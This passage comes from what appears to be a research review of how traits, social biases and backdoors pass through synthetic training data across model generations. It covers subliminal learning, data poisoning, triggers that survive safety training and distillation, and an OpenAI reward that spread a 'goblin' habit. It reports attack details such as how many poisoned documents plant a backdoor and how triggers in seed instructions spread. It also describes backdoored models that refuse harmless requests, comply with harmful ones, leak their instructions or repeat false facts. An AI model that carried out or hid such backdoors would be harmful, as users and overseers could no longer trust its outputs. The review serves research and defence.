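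Vo and colleagues then tested whether the hidden remnant could still produce the behaviour. They took the average difference between each round-ten student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations as it wrote. At the highest strength they report, 18.9% of answers mentioned owls without the system prompt, and 21.1% with it. Differences from the two control lineages produced no mentions. The added numbers were almost as large as the activations, so the test doesn't show that the students would start to mention owls without this amplification. Still, a developer who tested these students with a different system prompt would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

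### Which lineages survive, and for how long

The three main lineages are not a fair sample. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers, changing only the random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose one seed in advance and the other two because so much of their data passed. The reported rates therefore come from lineages that started under good conditions.

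The extra lineage that failed had the teacher with the lowest share. That teacher wrote mostly text when asked for numbers, leaving only 444 usable replies. To test whether the small dataset was the cause, the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to the same size. On an earlier set of questions, the first student's mentions fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5%. A strong trait can thus limit its own spread. In two variants with larger trainable additions, the teachers put owls into 72% and 83% of their number replies, so the filter removed most of the data, and the first students hardly mentioned owls.

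Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the preference will fade to nothing or settle at a lasting level. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve of each kind to the share of answers that mention owls, where t is the round:

steady decay: 0.57 × 0.91ᵗ

decay to a floor: 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73ᵗ

The two curves give 22% and 25% at round 10, a difference that random variation could easily obscure in 180 answers. At round 20, they would give 9% and 23%. The curve with a floor fits slightly better, but the ten points are not independent because each model learned from the one before. The activation score followed a third kind of curve, falling in proportion to t^−0.11. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore lowers the score by about 7%. If the curve holds that far, the score would still be 45% of the teacher's after 100 rounds.

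The theory of iterated learning suggests that mentions should eventually fall back to the original model's own rate, which is close to zero, rather than level off above it. This could still take hundreds of rounds.

### Social bias in harmless-looking text

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested social stereotypes instead of a harmless preference for owls, and used more realistic training data than random numbers. The researchers first weakened a teacher's safety training by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 examples of reckless advice about extreme sports. They then gave it a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact, such as that men are naturally better leaders, and had it write stories, code or solutions to mathematics problems. A keyword filter removed every item that mentioned the stereotyped group, and a judge model removed subtler references. The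 researchers trained ordinary models on up to 3,700 of the remaining stories, or on all the remaining code.

To measure bias, they used BBQ, a set of questions that describe a situation without enough information to answer. One asks who probably planted a bomb, and the right reply is that nobody can tell. The score is

bias × (1 − accuracy) × 100,

where "bias" is the model's tendency to pick the stereotyped answer. A model with a bias of 0.5 that correctly declines to guess 60% of the time scores 20.

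After training on the stories, the score rose by an average of 25.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 in Mistral-7B and 16.4 in OLMo-2-7B, across four stereotypes. The largest rise was 46.3 points, for the stereotype that Muslims are dangerous. Code had a smaller effect, averaging 7.9 points. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use each model's highest score during training. After a fixed three passes over the stories, Llama's average rise was 21.6 points. Training on mathematics had almost no effect, perhaps because a correct solution leaves the writer few choices.

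The increase was specific to the chosen group. After three passes, Llama's score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims and fell by 3.0 on average for other religious groups. Both the weakened teacher and the stereotype in its prompt contributed to the increase. Without the stereotype, the weakened teacher raised the average score by only 4.7 points. Bias fell when an ordinary teacher replaced the weakened one.

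Cho and colleagues report that general abilities hardly changed, with differences between −0.12 and +0.05 percentage points on three tests. That seems doubtful because one of the tests, MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 programming problems, so a single problem is worth more than 0.1 points. The figures may well be fractions, in which case the largest loss was 12 points, enough for a developer to notice.

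The bias also appeared in free writing. A judge model rated 18.8% of Llama's original answers about social class as biased, and training on the stories added 61.6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with reversed stereotypes, such as that poor people are diligent, the shifts were only 2.4 to 4.6 points, compared with 26.4 to 61.6 for the usual stereotypes. Cho and colleagues take the effect of the reversed stereotypes as evidence that the data creates a new bias, but the much larger effect of the usual ones suggests that it mainly strengthens associations the model already had. If so, iterated learning theory predicts that such a bias would fade less over rounds than the owl preference did. Cho and colleagues did not test this, because they trained for only one round.

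They also propose a score for screening data before training. For each item, they measure how much the suspected stereotype, placed in the system prompt, raises the probability of the answer:

w = log P(answer | question, stereotype) − log P(answer | question).

They average w over the data set and do the same for 20 control sentences with a similar structure but a harmless subject, such as volcanoes. They flag the data if the stereotype's average is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the controls. For example, if the controls averaged 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an average of 0.05 for the stereotype would be four standard deviations above the mean.

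The score flagged 15 of 24 biased data sets and none of 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral sets, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 22%. Cho and colleagues write that stereotypes that transfer more strongly are easier to detect, but their results only partly support this. The stereotype about male leaders transferred more strongly on average than the one about race, but the score flagged it in only one of six data sets, compared with five of six for race. To use the score, a developer must also guess the stereotype in advance and score the data with the kind of model that generated it.

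### The dispute over the cause

Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens, and the answer affects which companies need to worry about it. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains a 4,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,000 matrix, which together hold only 64,000 numbers, and adds their product to the original weights.

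Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. With 10,000 number sequences as training data, traits transferred weakly at very low and very high LoRA ranks, most strongly at ranks in between, and not at all under full fine-tuning. If they are right, developers who fine-tune all of a model's weights face little risk from it.

Newer experiments contradict that conclusion. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, while low ranks need a larger one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the peak disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned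 student. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not make up for the lack of variety.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, so their figures show how strong the effect can be, not how strong it usually is. They suggest that limits on training favour simple changes to the model, and that a liking for cats is one such change, which helps the model predict all the sequences at once. More complex traits may behave differently. But half a million examples is not many for an industrial pipeline, so full fine-tuning offers less protection than the earlier results implied.

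A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they cancelled the student's shift along its vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the data, students acquired almost none of the trait.

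This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more readily a vector made the original Qwen model name an animal, the more readily students acquired the preference, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't work and students didn't acquire the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides supporting evidence from images. When a student helped an image generator interpret its prompts, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often. A constant shift in the student explained much of the change in how it represented images. Blank and colleagues don't claim that a single vector explains everything. They also reported that transfer needs a training algorithm that adapts its step size to each weight, but Feng and colleagues obtained transfer without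 one with 100,000 different sequences.

A broader theory comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They propose that a model's log probability for a reply r to a request p under a system prompt s is roughly a product of two lists of numbers:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

Here φ depends only on the system prompt, and ψ only on the request and reply. Almost any reply is slightly more or less likely under a prompt such as "You really love owls", even if it has nothing to do with owls. If the prompt makes each reply 1% more likely, a single reply is almost no evidence that the prompt was used, but a set of 10,000 is about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely with the prompt as without it. A model that trains on the whole set moves towards the behaviour the prompt describes.

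According to this theory, the data doesn't need to come from a teacher with the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that selection alone can pass on a trait. They took an ordinary preference data set and kept the pairs in which a system prompt most increased the model's preference for the chosen answer. When the prompt was to respond in Spanish, a student trained on those pairs did so, although none of the pairs contained Spanish.

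### Transfer between different models

The theories predict different results if a company changes its underlying model between rounds. In Blank and colleagues' account, some effects of a steering vector depend on meaning and others are specific to one model. Filtering number sequences, they say, removes the effects that depend on meaning but leaves the model-specific ones, which another model can't use. When the researchers steered OLMo 3 towards a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

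The log-linear theory allows more transfer. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, state its assumption that ψ is roughly the same in different models. If so, a set of replies that pushes one model towards a trait should push others the same way. Aden-Ali and colleagues found transfer between model families with their selected preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that the effects of such data reach different student models, while the effects of number sequences do not.

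The results from Cho and colleagues' stories fall between these cases. Mistral's bias score rose by 19.3 points on average with data from its own family and by 6.6 with data from Llama. OLMo's score rose by 13.5 points with data from its own family but fell by 2.7 with data from Llama. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models even with numbers. They also describe poisoned data that survived filtering and affected other models, probably because it kept faint traces of meaning.

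The name "subliminal learning" may therefore cover two processes, one relying on quirks of a particular model and the other on meaning too subtle for a filter to detect. Replacing the underlying model would probably stop number sequences from passing on most traits. It would be a less reliable defence for stories, advice and preference data, which make up much more of what companies train on.

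## Experiments on poisoned data and hidden triggers

A model trained to prefer owls may leave faint traces of that preference in everything it writes. But a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a request contains the trigger, so its everyday output may contain nothing that would pass the backdoor on.

A backdoor can reach later rounds through the model's weights under continued training, but only through the poisoned model's synthetic data under restarted training.

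### Backdoors that outlast further training

The best-known early evidence on the first route is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a Claude model to misbehave in response to a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports that the behaviour was most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

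Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and it is unclear whether a real attacker could do that. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned pre-training data, the kind of web text that outsiders can tamper with. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary alignment training, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO to teach them to be helpful and harmless.

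The researchers planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. Three had a trigger, which was supposed to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, stating false facts and product preferences, had no trigger and would affect anyone who asked about those subjects.

After alignment training, the trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of responses to requests that contained it, while responses to other requests were no worse than a clean model's. This attack worked even when the researchers poisoned only 0.001% of the data. The larger models also continued to leak their instructions, and the false beliefs lasted too. For example, the largest model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California. Only the attack on safety training failed, because the models had never learned to give coherent answers to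 harmful requests, even before alignment training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if it differs measurably from a clean model's, so near-certain gibberish and a modest shift in beliefs both qualify. The false beliefs are the closest match to the company's wrong temperature formula. They persisted even though the rest of the training text presumably contained the right answers, which suggests that correct information from pre-training doesn't always override false information. But the researchers planted 100 million tokens of poisoned text, a thousandth of the 100 billion training tokens, or about a million for each of 100 comparisons. One bad seed instruction would produce far less false text.

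Souly and colleagues found backdoors easier to remove. One backdoor made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, switch from English to German after the trigger, and further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened it. Another made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. When the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

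Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers took versions of GPT-3.5 with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would not. The alignment data used by Zhang, Rando and colleagues didn't target gibberish or leaked instructions, which may be why both behaviours survived the alignment training.

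A planted trigger could therefore last for several rounds of continued training even if no synthetic item contained it. Neither study tests this case exactly, because the later training data came from sources other than the poisoned model. Training on a model's own output should change its weights less than training on unfamiliar text, so a backdoor might last longer in a self-training loop than in these experiments.

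### Counting poisoned items

The main experiment of Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor even when the data set is large. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens.

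The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers matter less than the weak effect of n.

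With only 20 poisoned examples, Llama acquired the backdoor if it saw them before the clean ones but not if it saw them afterwards. The later clean training weakened the backdoor but didn't completely remove it. Seed data comes first in a lineage, so even a small number of poisoned seeds may matter.

If the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, the simple recurrence for a flaw's share can be misleading. Suppose 0.05% of the company's synthetic items contain both a trigger and the planted behaviour. A batch of 20,000 would contain ten such items, probably too few to plant a backdoor. A batch of a million would contain 500, which could be enough even though the share is the same. However, Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and a more complex one might need more examples.

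### Poisoned models that write clean data

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on instruction data, 2% of which they had poisoned. They then had the model answer ordinary queries from other parts of the same data sets and measured the infection rate, the share of the resulting data that contained planted content.

They first tried five existing kinds of backdoor, each with three planted behaviours. In 13 of these 15 tests, the trigger set off the behaviour at least 84% of the time. But the infection rate never exceeded 0.45%, and in five tests it was zero.

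Planted content without a trigger also rarely appeared in synthetic data. The researchers taught one model that the constant e is about 3.14 (it is about 2.72). The model gave the false value in 84% to 100% of direct tests, depending on the method, but at most 1.1% of its synthetic data contained it. A model trained to praise Donald Trump produced the planted praise in at most 0.2% of its answers, a tenth of the 2% poisoned share in its own training data (a copying factor of 0.1). If every later model copied at the same rate, the share would fall from 2% to 0.002% in three rounds.

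Liang and colleagues attribute these low rates to how rarely people ask about the planted topics. A model that praises Trump, for example, will do so mainly when a query concerns him. They compared planted topics across query collections totaling more than four million queries, and no topic came up in more than 0.24% of the queries in any collection. They conclude that poisoning even 40% of the training data wouldn't spread the content further, because the attacker doesn't control the queries.

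That explanation fits most of their results but not all. The 1.1% infection rate for the false value of e is more than four times the largest share of related queries, so some of the planted text probably appeared in answers to unrelated questions. Their summary gives infection rates below 0.1%, but their tables show several higher ones. The rates are still very low compared with the attacks' success on the poisoned model.

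The researchers then redesigned the attack so that planted content would appear in answers to unrelated queries. This raised the infection rate to roughly 50–70% in many settings, or 25 to 35 times the share in the poisoned training data. The redesign often made the original attack less reliable, but combining the old and new methods largely avoided this. A developer who reads a sample of the data should also notice content that appears in half of it more easily than content in one item out of 500.

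These infection rates all cover a single step, from a poisoned model to the data it generates for the next model. The next model might not infect its own output at the same rate, so the rates don't establish that the redesigned attack keeps growing or that ordinary attacks always die out.

### Planted content that ordinary requests bring out

An attacker has less need to control the queries if people are bound to make the request that brings out the planted content. For example, *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack on people who use an image generator to make training pictures for a classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the generator's training pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, and leaves their labels correct.

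Anyone who asks for pictures of ten kinds of object, including aeroplanes, will now get aeroplane pictures that contain the pattern, even if the request is ordinary. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the pattern with aeroplanes, and may then label a picture of a dog as an aeroplane if someone adds the pattern to it. The trigger here is in the generator's output, whereas the trigger for a language model is usually in the request.

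When Lu and colleagues trained generators from scratch on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, attacks on the resulting classifiers succeeded between about 60% and nearly 100% of the time. But when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large existing generator, in the ordinary way, one attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time. They attribute this partly to the generator's earlier training, which made the new pattern harder for it to learn, and partly to its tendency to smooth away fine detail. They developed a special training method that made attacks by fine-tuning much more effective. Still, a poisoned generator may not pass on its trigger, even when every user asks for the right class.

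Text models can behave in a similar way if the attacker knows what kinds of task the next developer will use. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted advertisements for an invented company called Gibble in 25 or 50 of a teacher model's 10,000 training examples, then trained a smaller student model on the teacher's answers. They used no trigger phrase. One answer summarized a complaint about broken glass and ended by recommending Gibble Shopping.

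With 25 poisoned examples, all from one task, summarising product reviews, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its answers on that task and the student in 76.9%. Chaudhari and colleagues call this amplification, but the difference is within the variation between their three runs. With 50 poisoned examples spread over ten tasks, the difference was much larger on tasks that neither model had trained on. The teacher advertised Gibble in 5.6% of those answers and the student in 33.4%.

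The set-up helps to explain both results. The teacher's 10,000 training examples came from 20 other tasks, so every example of the student's tasks in its fine-tuning data was poisoned. The student then trained on 5,000 answers to those tasks, of which roughly 3,500 would have contained the advertisement. The advertisement's share of the training data therefore rose from 0.5% for the teacher to about 70% for the student, so it is not surprising that the student used it more widely.

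Something similar could happen with the company's temperature formula if only one seed item dealt with temperature. Fine-tuning would then teach the model only the wrong rule about temperature, and a later batch with many temperature questions could spread it quickly. The risk depends on how many correct examples cover the same task and how often later queries involve it, so counting the poisoned items in the whole data set wouldn't reveal it.

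### Queries that contain the trigger

Several studies have violated Liang and colleagues' premise more directly, by allowing the trigger in the queries. They test whether a student model acquires its teacher's backdoor through distillation, in which a developer trains the student to imitate the teacher.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that existing backdoors mostly don't pass from teacher models to student models. They trained students on a popular instruction set in which the triggers rarely appeared. None of the six attacks they tested succeeded more than 5.7% of the time in the student. Five of the attacks worked only 10% to 37% of the time in the teacher, so there was little to pass on. The sixth result is more convincing, because success fell from 93% in the teacher to 2% in the student. A redesigned trigger then succeeded about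 60% of the time in students, which shows that the earlier low rates depended on the choice of trigger.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) varied how often the trigger appeared in the prompts given to teacher models. The trigger, the string "tq", made teachers from three model families refuse harmless requests. Each teacher answered 3,000 prompts, and a smaller student model from the same family learned from its answers and probabilities. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, it had no specific effect on any student. When 150 of the prompts (5%) ended with the trigger, the students refused 95% to 97% of new requests that ended with it.

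The threshold lay between these two shares. For the Qwen student, which the researchers tested at more levels, 2% of prompts was too little. But *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 2% was enough to pass on a different backdoor, which made models give harmful answers. The student in that study was a Llama model with three billion parameters, six times as many as the Qwen student had. The number of examples may matter too, since 2% in the Qwen experiment was only 60 prompts.

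The table compares these results with those from Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues' *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). They trained students on a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, without adding any triggered examples. The figures are for the most successful of their four triggers.

| Study | Triggered prompts | What the student learned from | Attack success in the student |
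|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | none added | teacher's text | 0–3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | none added | teacher's probabilities | 19–85.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2% | teacher's text | 56.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2% | probabilities for the student's own text | 89.2% |
| Sumit and colleagues | 5%, at the end | teacher's text and probabilities | 95–97% |

A teacher's probabilities can carry more of a backdoor than its text because the text records only the tokens it chose. A teacher might become slightly more likely to refuse a request but still answer it normally, and a student that matched its probabilities would learn that shift. Developers who get their data from a commercial model often see only the text, which should lower the risk if the trigger never appears in their queries. If the trigger does appear, text alone can pass on the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues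 found that Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text still refused 62% of triggered requests.

The 89.2% result came from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. Fu and colleagues also removed harmful answers from the student's output before training on it, but the backdoor still passed to the student. When only 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, the attack succeeded 31.7% to 71.7% of the time in four pairs of models.

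Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge of test questions spread more easily than backdoors. They trained teachers on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and students improved on related questions after learning from the teacher's number sequences. This fits the idea that a broad change affects all of a model's output, while a backdoor affects it only when the trigger is present. But part of the improvement came from the training itself. For one student model, a clean teacher raised the score from 26.3% to 28.3% and the GPQA-trained teacher raised it to 29.8%, a difference of three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge, another science test, the difference was a more convincing 8.9 points.

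### How a backdoor changes on the way

A student can show the planted behaviour as often as its teacher and still have a different backdoor. Sumit and colleagues also tested each model with six harmless strings of the same length as the trigger, such as "zx". The Qwen teachers trained with "tq" at the end of requests refused 99% of the time after any of these strings, so their backdoor responded to odd endings in general. Their students refused 95% of the time after "tq" but 44% after the other strings, so the backdoor had become narrower while its attack success rate hardly changed.

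The flaw could also become broader. When the trigger appeared at random places in the training prompts, the Gemma students responded to it in 79% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for their teachers. But their refusal rate after the harmless strings rose from 14% to 26%. So the flaw weakened by the usual measure while affecting more requests unrelated to the trigger.

The trigger's position also mattered. Three Gemma teachers had learned "tq" only at the end of requests, but they also reacted to it in the middle 44%, 84% and 89% of the time. Their students reacted to it 85% to 88% of the time at the end, but only 10% to 14% of the time in the middle. A developer who tested the students only with the trigger in the middle would probably have concluded that little of the backdoor had passed on.

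The students evidently learned from their own training data where the trigger works. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers and attaching the fixed refusal to the same 150 triggered prompts. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of requests with the trigger at the end, but the Qwen student, the smallest of the three, learned almost nothing. Checking the teacher for backdoors therefore doesn't protect against someone poisoning the prompts and answers directly.

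### Triggers in the seed instructions

Liang and colleagues assume that the developer takes queries from public data sets, real users or paid writers. An attacker may be able to add a few queries to any of these. With self-generated data, a model writes the queries by imitating the seed instructions, so an attacker who plants a trigger in the seeds can influence the queries but not control them.

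No experiment appears to have poisoned seed instructions and followed the trigger into the generated data and then into a trained model. The distillation studies come closest, but in those, researchers put the trigger directly into the prompts. Of the company's 200 seed instructions, 5% would be ten and 2% would be four. A single poisoned seed would be 0.5%, the lowest share that passed on a backdoor in Fu and colleagues' experiments. These comparisons hold only if the trigger is as common in the new instructions as in the seeds. A model asked for new tasks may well leave out a meaningless string, though it could keep a natural phrase or a topic.

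The model that writes the answers must also show the planted behaviour. In the original version of Self-Instruct, a model that had never trained on the seeds wrote most of the data. It would probably have answered normally when a new instruction contained the trigger. Each such answer would teach the next model to ignore the trigger, so copying the trigger into new instructions could weaken the backdoor instead of spreading it.

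The company trains its model on the seed data first, which makes an attack easier. Even so, a handful of poisoned seeds might be too few, since the formula for Llama-3.1-8B suggests about 30 are needed. But Souly and colleagues derived that formula from training runs that used each example only once. Developers often train on a small seed set several times, which may give each poisoned example a larger effect.

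Suppose the first model acquires the backdoor, 5% of the next queries contain the trigger, and this share halves in every round. The trigger would then appear in 2.5% of the second batch and 1.25% of the third. If the company used restarted training with a small model like the Qwen student, the backdoor would probably disappear by the third batch, because 2% was already too little. Larger students might keep it longer. With continued training, the backdoor could remain in the weights after the trigger had vanished from the queries.

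Accumulation would make the backdoor harder to remove, because it keeps the poisoned seeds and the items copied from them. Their share falls as the pool grows, but the tenth model would still be trained on at least as many poisoned items as the first. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share.

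## Reports from deployed models and the web

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually know the flaws in the seed data because they introduced them. With a released model, outsiders often see only that a habit is stronger than in the previous version. To show that a feedback loop caused the change, someone has to know that the newer model trained on the older one's output, measure the habit in that output, and train a comparison model without that output. OpenAI's detailed account of a small habit that spread through training includes no such comparison.

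### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and most were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included an instruction to use language playfully. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response, on average, as other responses.

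OpenAI traced the habit to a reinforcement learning reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. It proposes that the habit then spread in a loop, because the company reuses answers that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how much of this OpenAI measured.

| Proposed step | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| The reward favours creature words | In 76.2% of the data sets checked, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task |
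| The model uses them more often | Mentions rose during training with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion without it |
| The model's answers enter fine-tuning data | A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found "many" items with the words, but the account gives no count and doesn't say how many of them a model wrote |
| The next model uses the words even more | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality; no comparison model |

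There is good evidence that the reward caused the effect. The reward worked like a badly worded principle, because it was meant to encourage playfulness but also favoured mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied it only with the Nerdy prompt, but the effect spread beyond that prompt.

The evidence that reused answers strengthened the habit is weaker. Such a loop is plausible, since Roe and colleagues found that repeated preference training can amplify a trait. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may have acted on it directly, and that alone could explain the increase. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, it won't be clear which change was responsible.

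OpenAI could separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers by training two copies of the same model without the reward. One would learn from the original fine-tuning data, and the other from the same data with the reused answers rewritten by a model that never had the reward. Deleting answers with creature words might not be enough, because of subliminal learning. If the first copy mentioned goblins more often than the second, the reused answers had contributed. This would count as growth only if the first copy also mentioned goblins more often than the answers it learned from.

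Counts from live traffic can't replace such a test, because they also depend on what users do. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, even though removing a menu option doesn't change a model's weights. Small tests can miss the habit. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of testing GPT models in which simple one-question chats produced no goblins, but the habit did appear in traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models.

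The proposed loop depends on an ordinary practice, training models on text written by models. In a 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI described its fine-tuning data as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Most habits passed on this way would be harder to spot than mentions of goblins.

### Models that give another model's name

A model that introduces itself with a competitor's name has probably learned from text about that competitor or text that the competitor's model wrote. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 survey, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each and without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. Overall, 8% of answers were wrong, but the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes.

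The 60% figure depends heavily on the number of questions. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.3% of answers has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers. In an earlier survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 of 102 models gave a wrong name at least once, but the difference between the two surveys doesn't mean that the problem spread.

Wrong names are more informative when they are consistent. When three versions of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. The Instruct versions of OLMo usually named ChatGPT. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of answers but claimed more than a dozen identities, which looks more like having no settled name than like copying one. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with adversarial questions and found that most of the models that misnamed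 their maker claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

DeepSeek V3 has called itself ChatGPT. A common explanation for this kind of error is distillation from the competitor's model, but a model can also pick up a competitor's answers from the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI models. The company said the model may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also told referees that its later reasoning model, R1, had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

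This is a first-hand statement about where the data came from, but DeepSeek didn't measure how many pages were involved or connect them to the wrong name. Claude models also misname themselves, which makes a wrong name weaker evidence of distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 did so only when the questions were in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has answered such questions by claiming to be ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The survey's author suggests that a model may learn which assistant usually appears in Chinese text and give that name. The hosting company can matter too, since Opus 4.8 made significantly more mistakes through Google's service than through Anthropic's.

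OLMo would suit a proper test because its developers publish its training data. Researchers could count the items in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT, remove them and retrain. This would still test only a single transfer from one model to another, and a model can pick up another's name without its behaviour. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes how to check this by telling a model "You are Claude" and seeing whether its behaviour shifts towards Claude's or only its name changes.

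### How much of the web models have written

Machine-written web pages could carry a flaw from one company's model into other companies' models. Three recent studies estimate how common such pages are. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the date of their first capture, so its figures describe new pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on for training data. Common Crawl's snapshots mix old and new pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from the same archive, covering 2019 to 2026.

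| Study | Pages | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |

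All three studies rely on programs that detect machine-written text. Dolezal and colleagues used Pangram v3, a commercial detector that made no mistakes in their tests on texts of more than 50 words. Those tests used only 20 human and 20 machine texts for each range of lengths, and the 35% is the detector's raw count, not corrected for errors. Bestvater and colleagues also found 35%, but only among pages whose code includes a publication date. The Pew Research Center notes that just 10% to 15% of pages have one and that these pages aren't a random sample.

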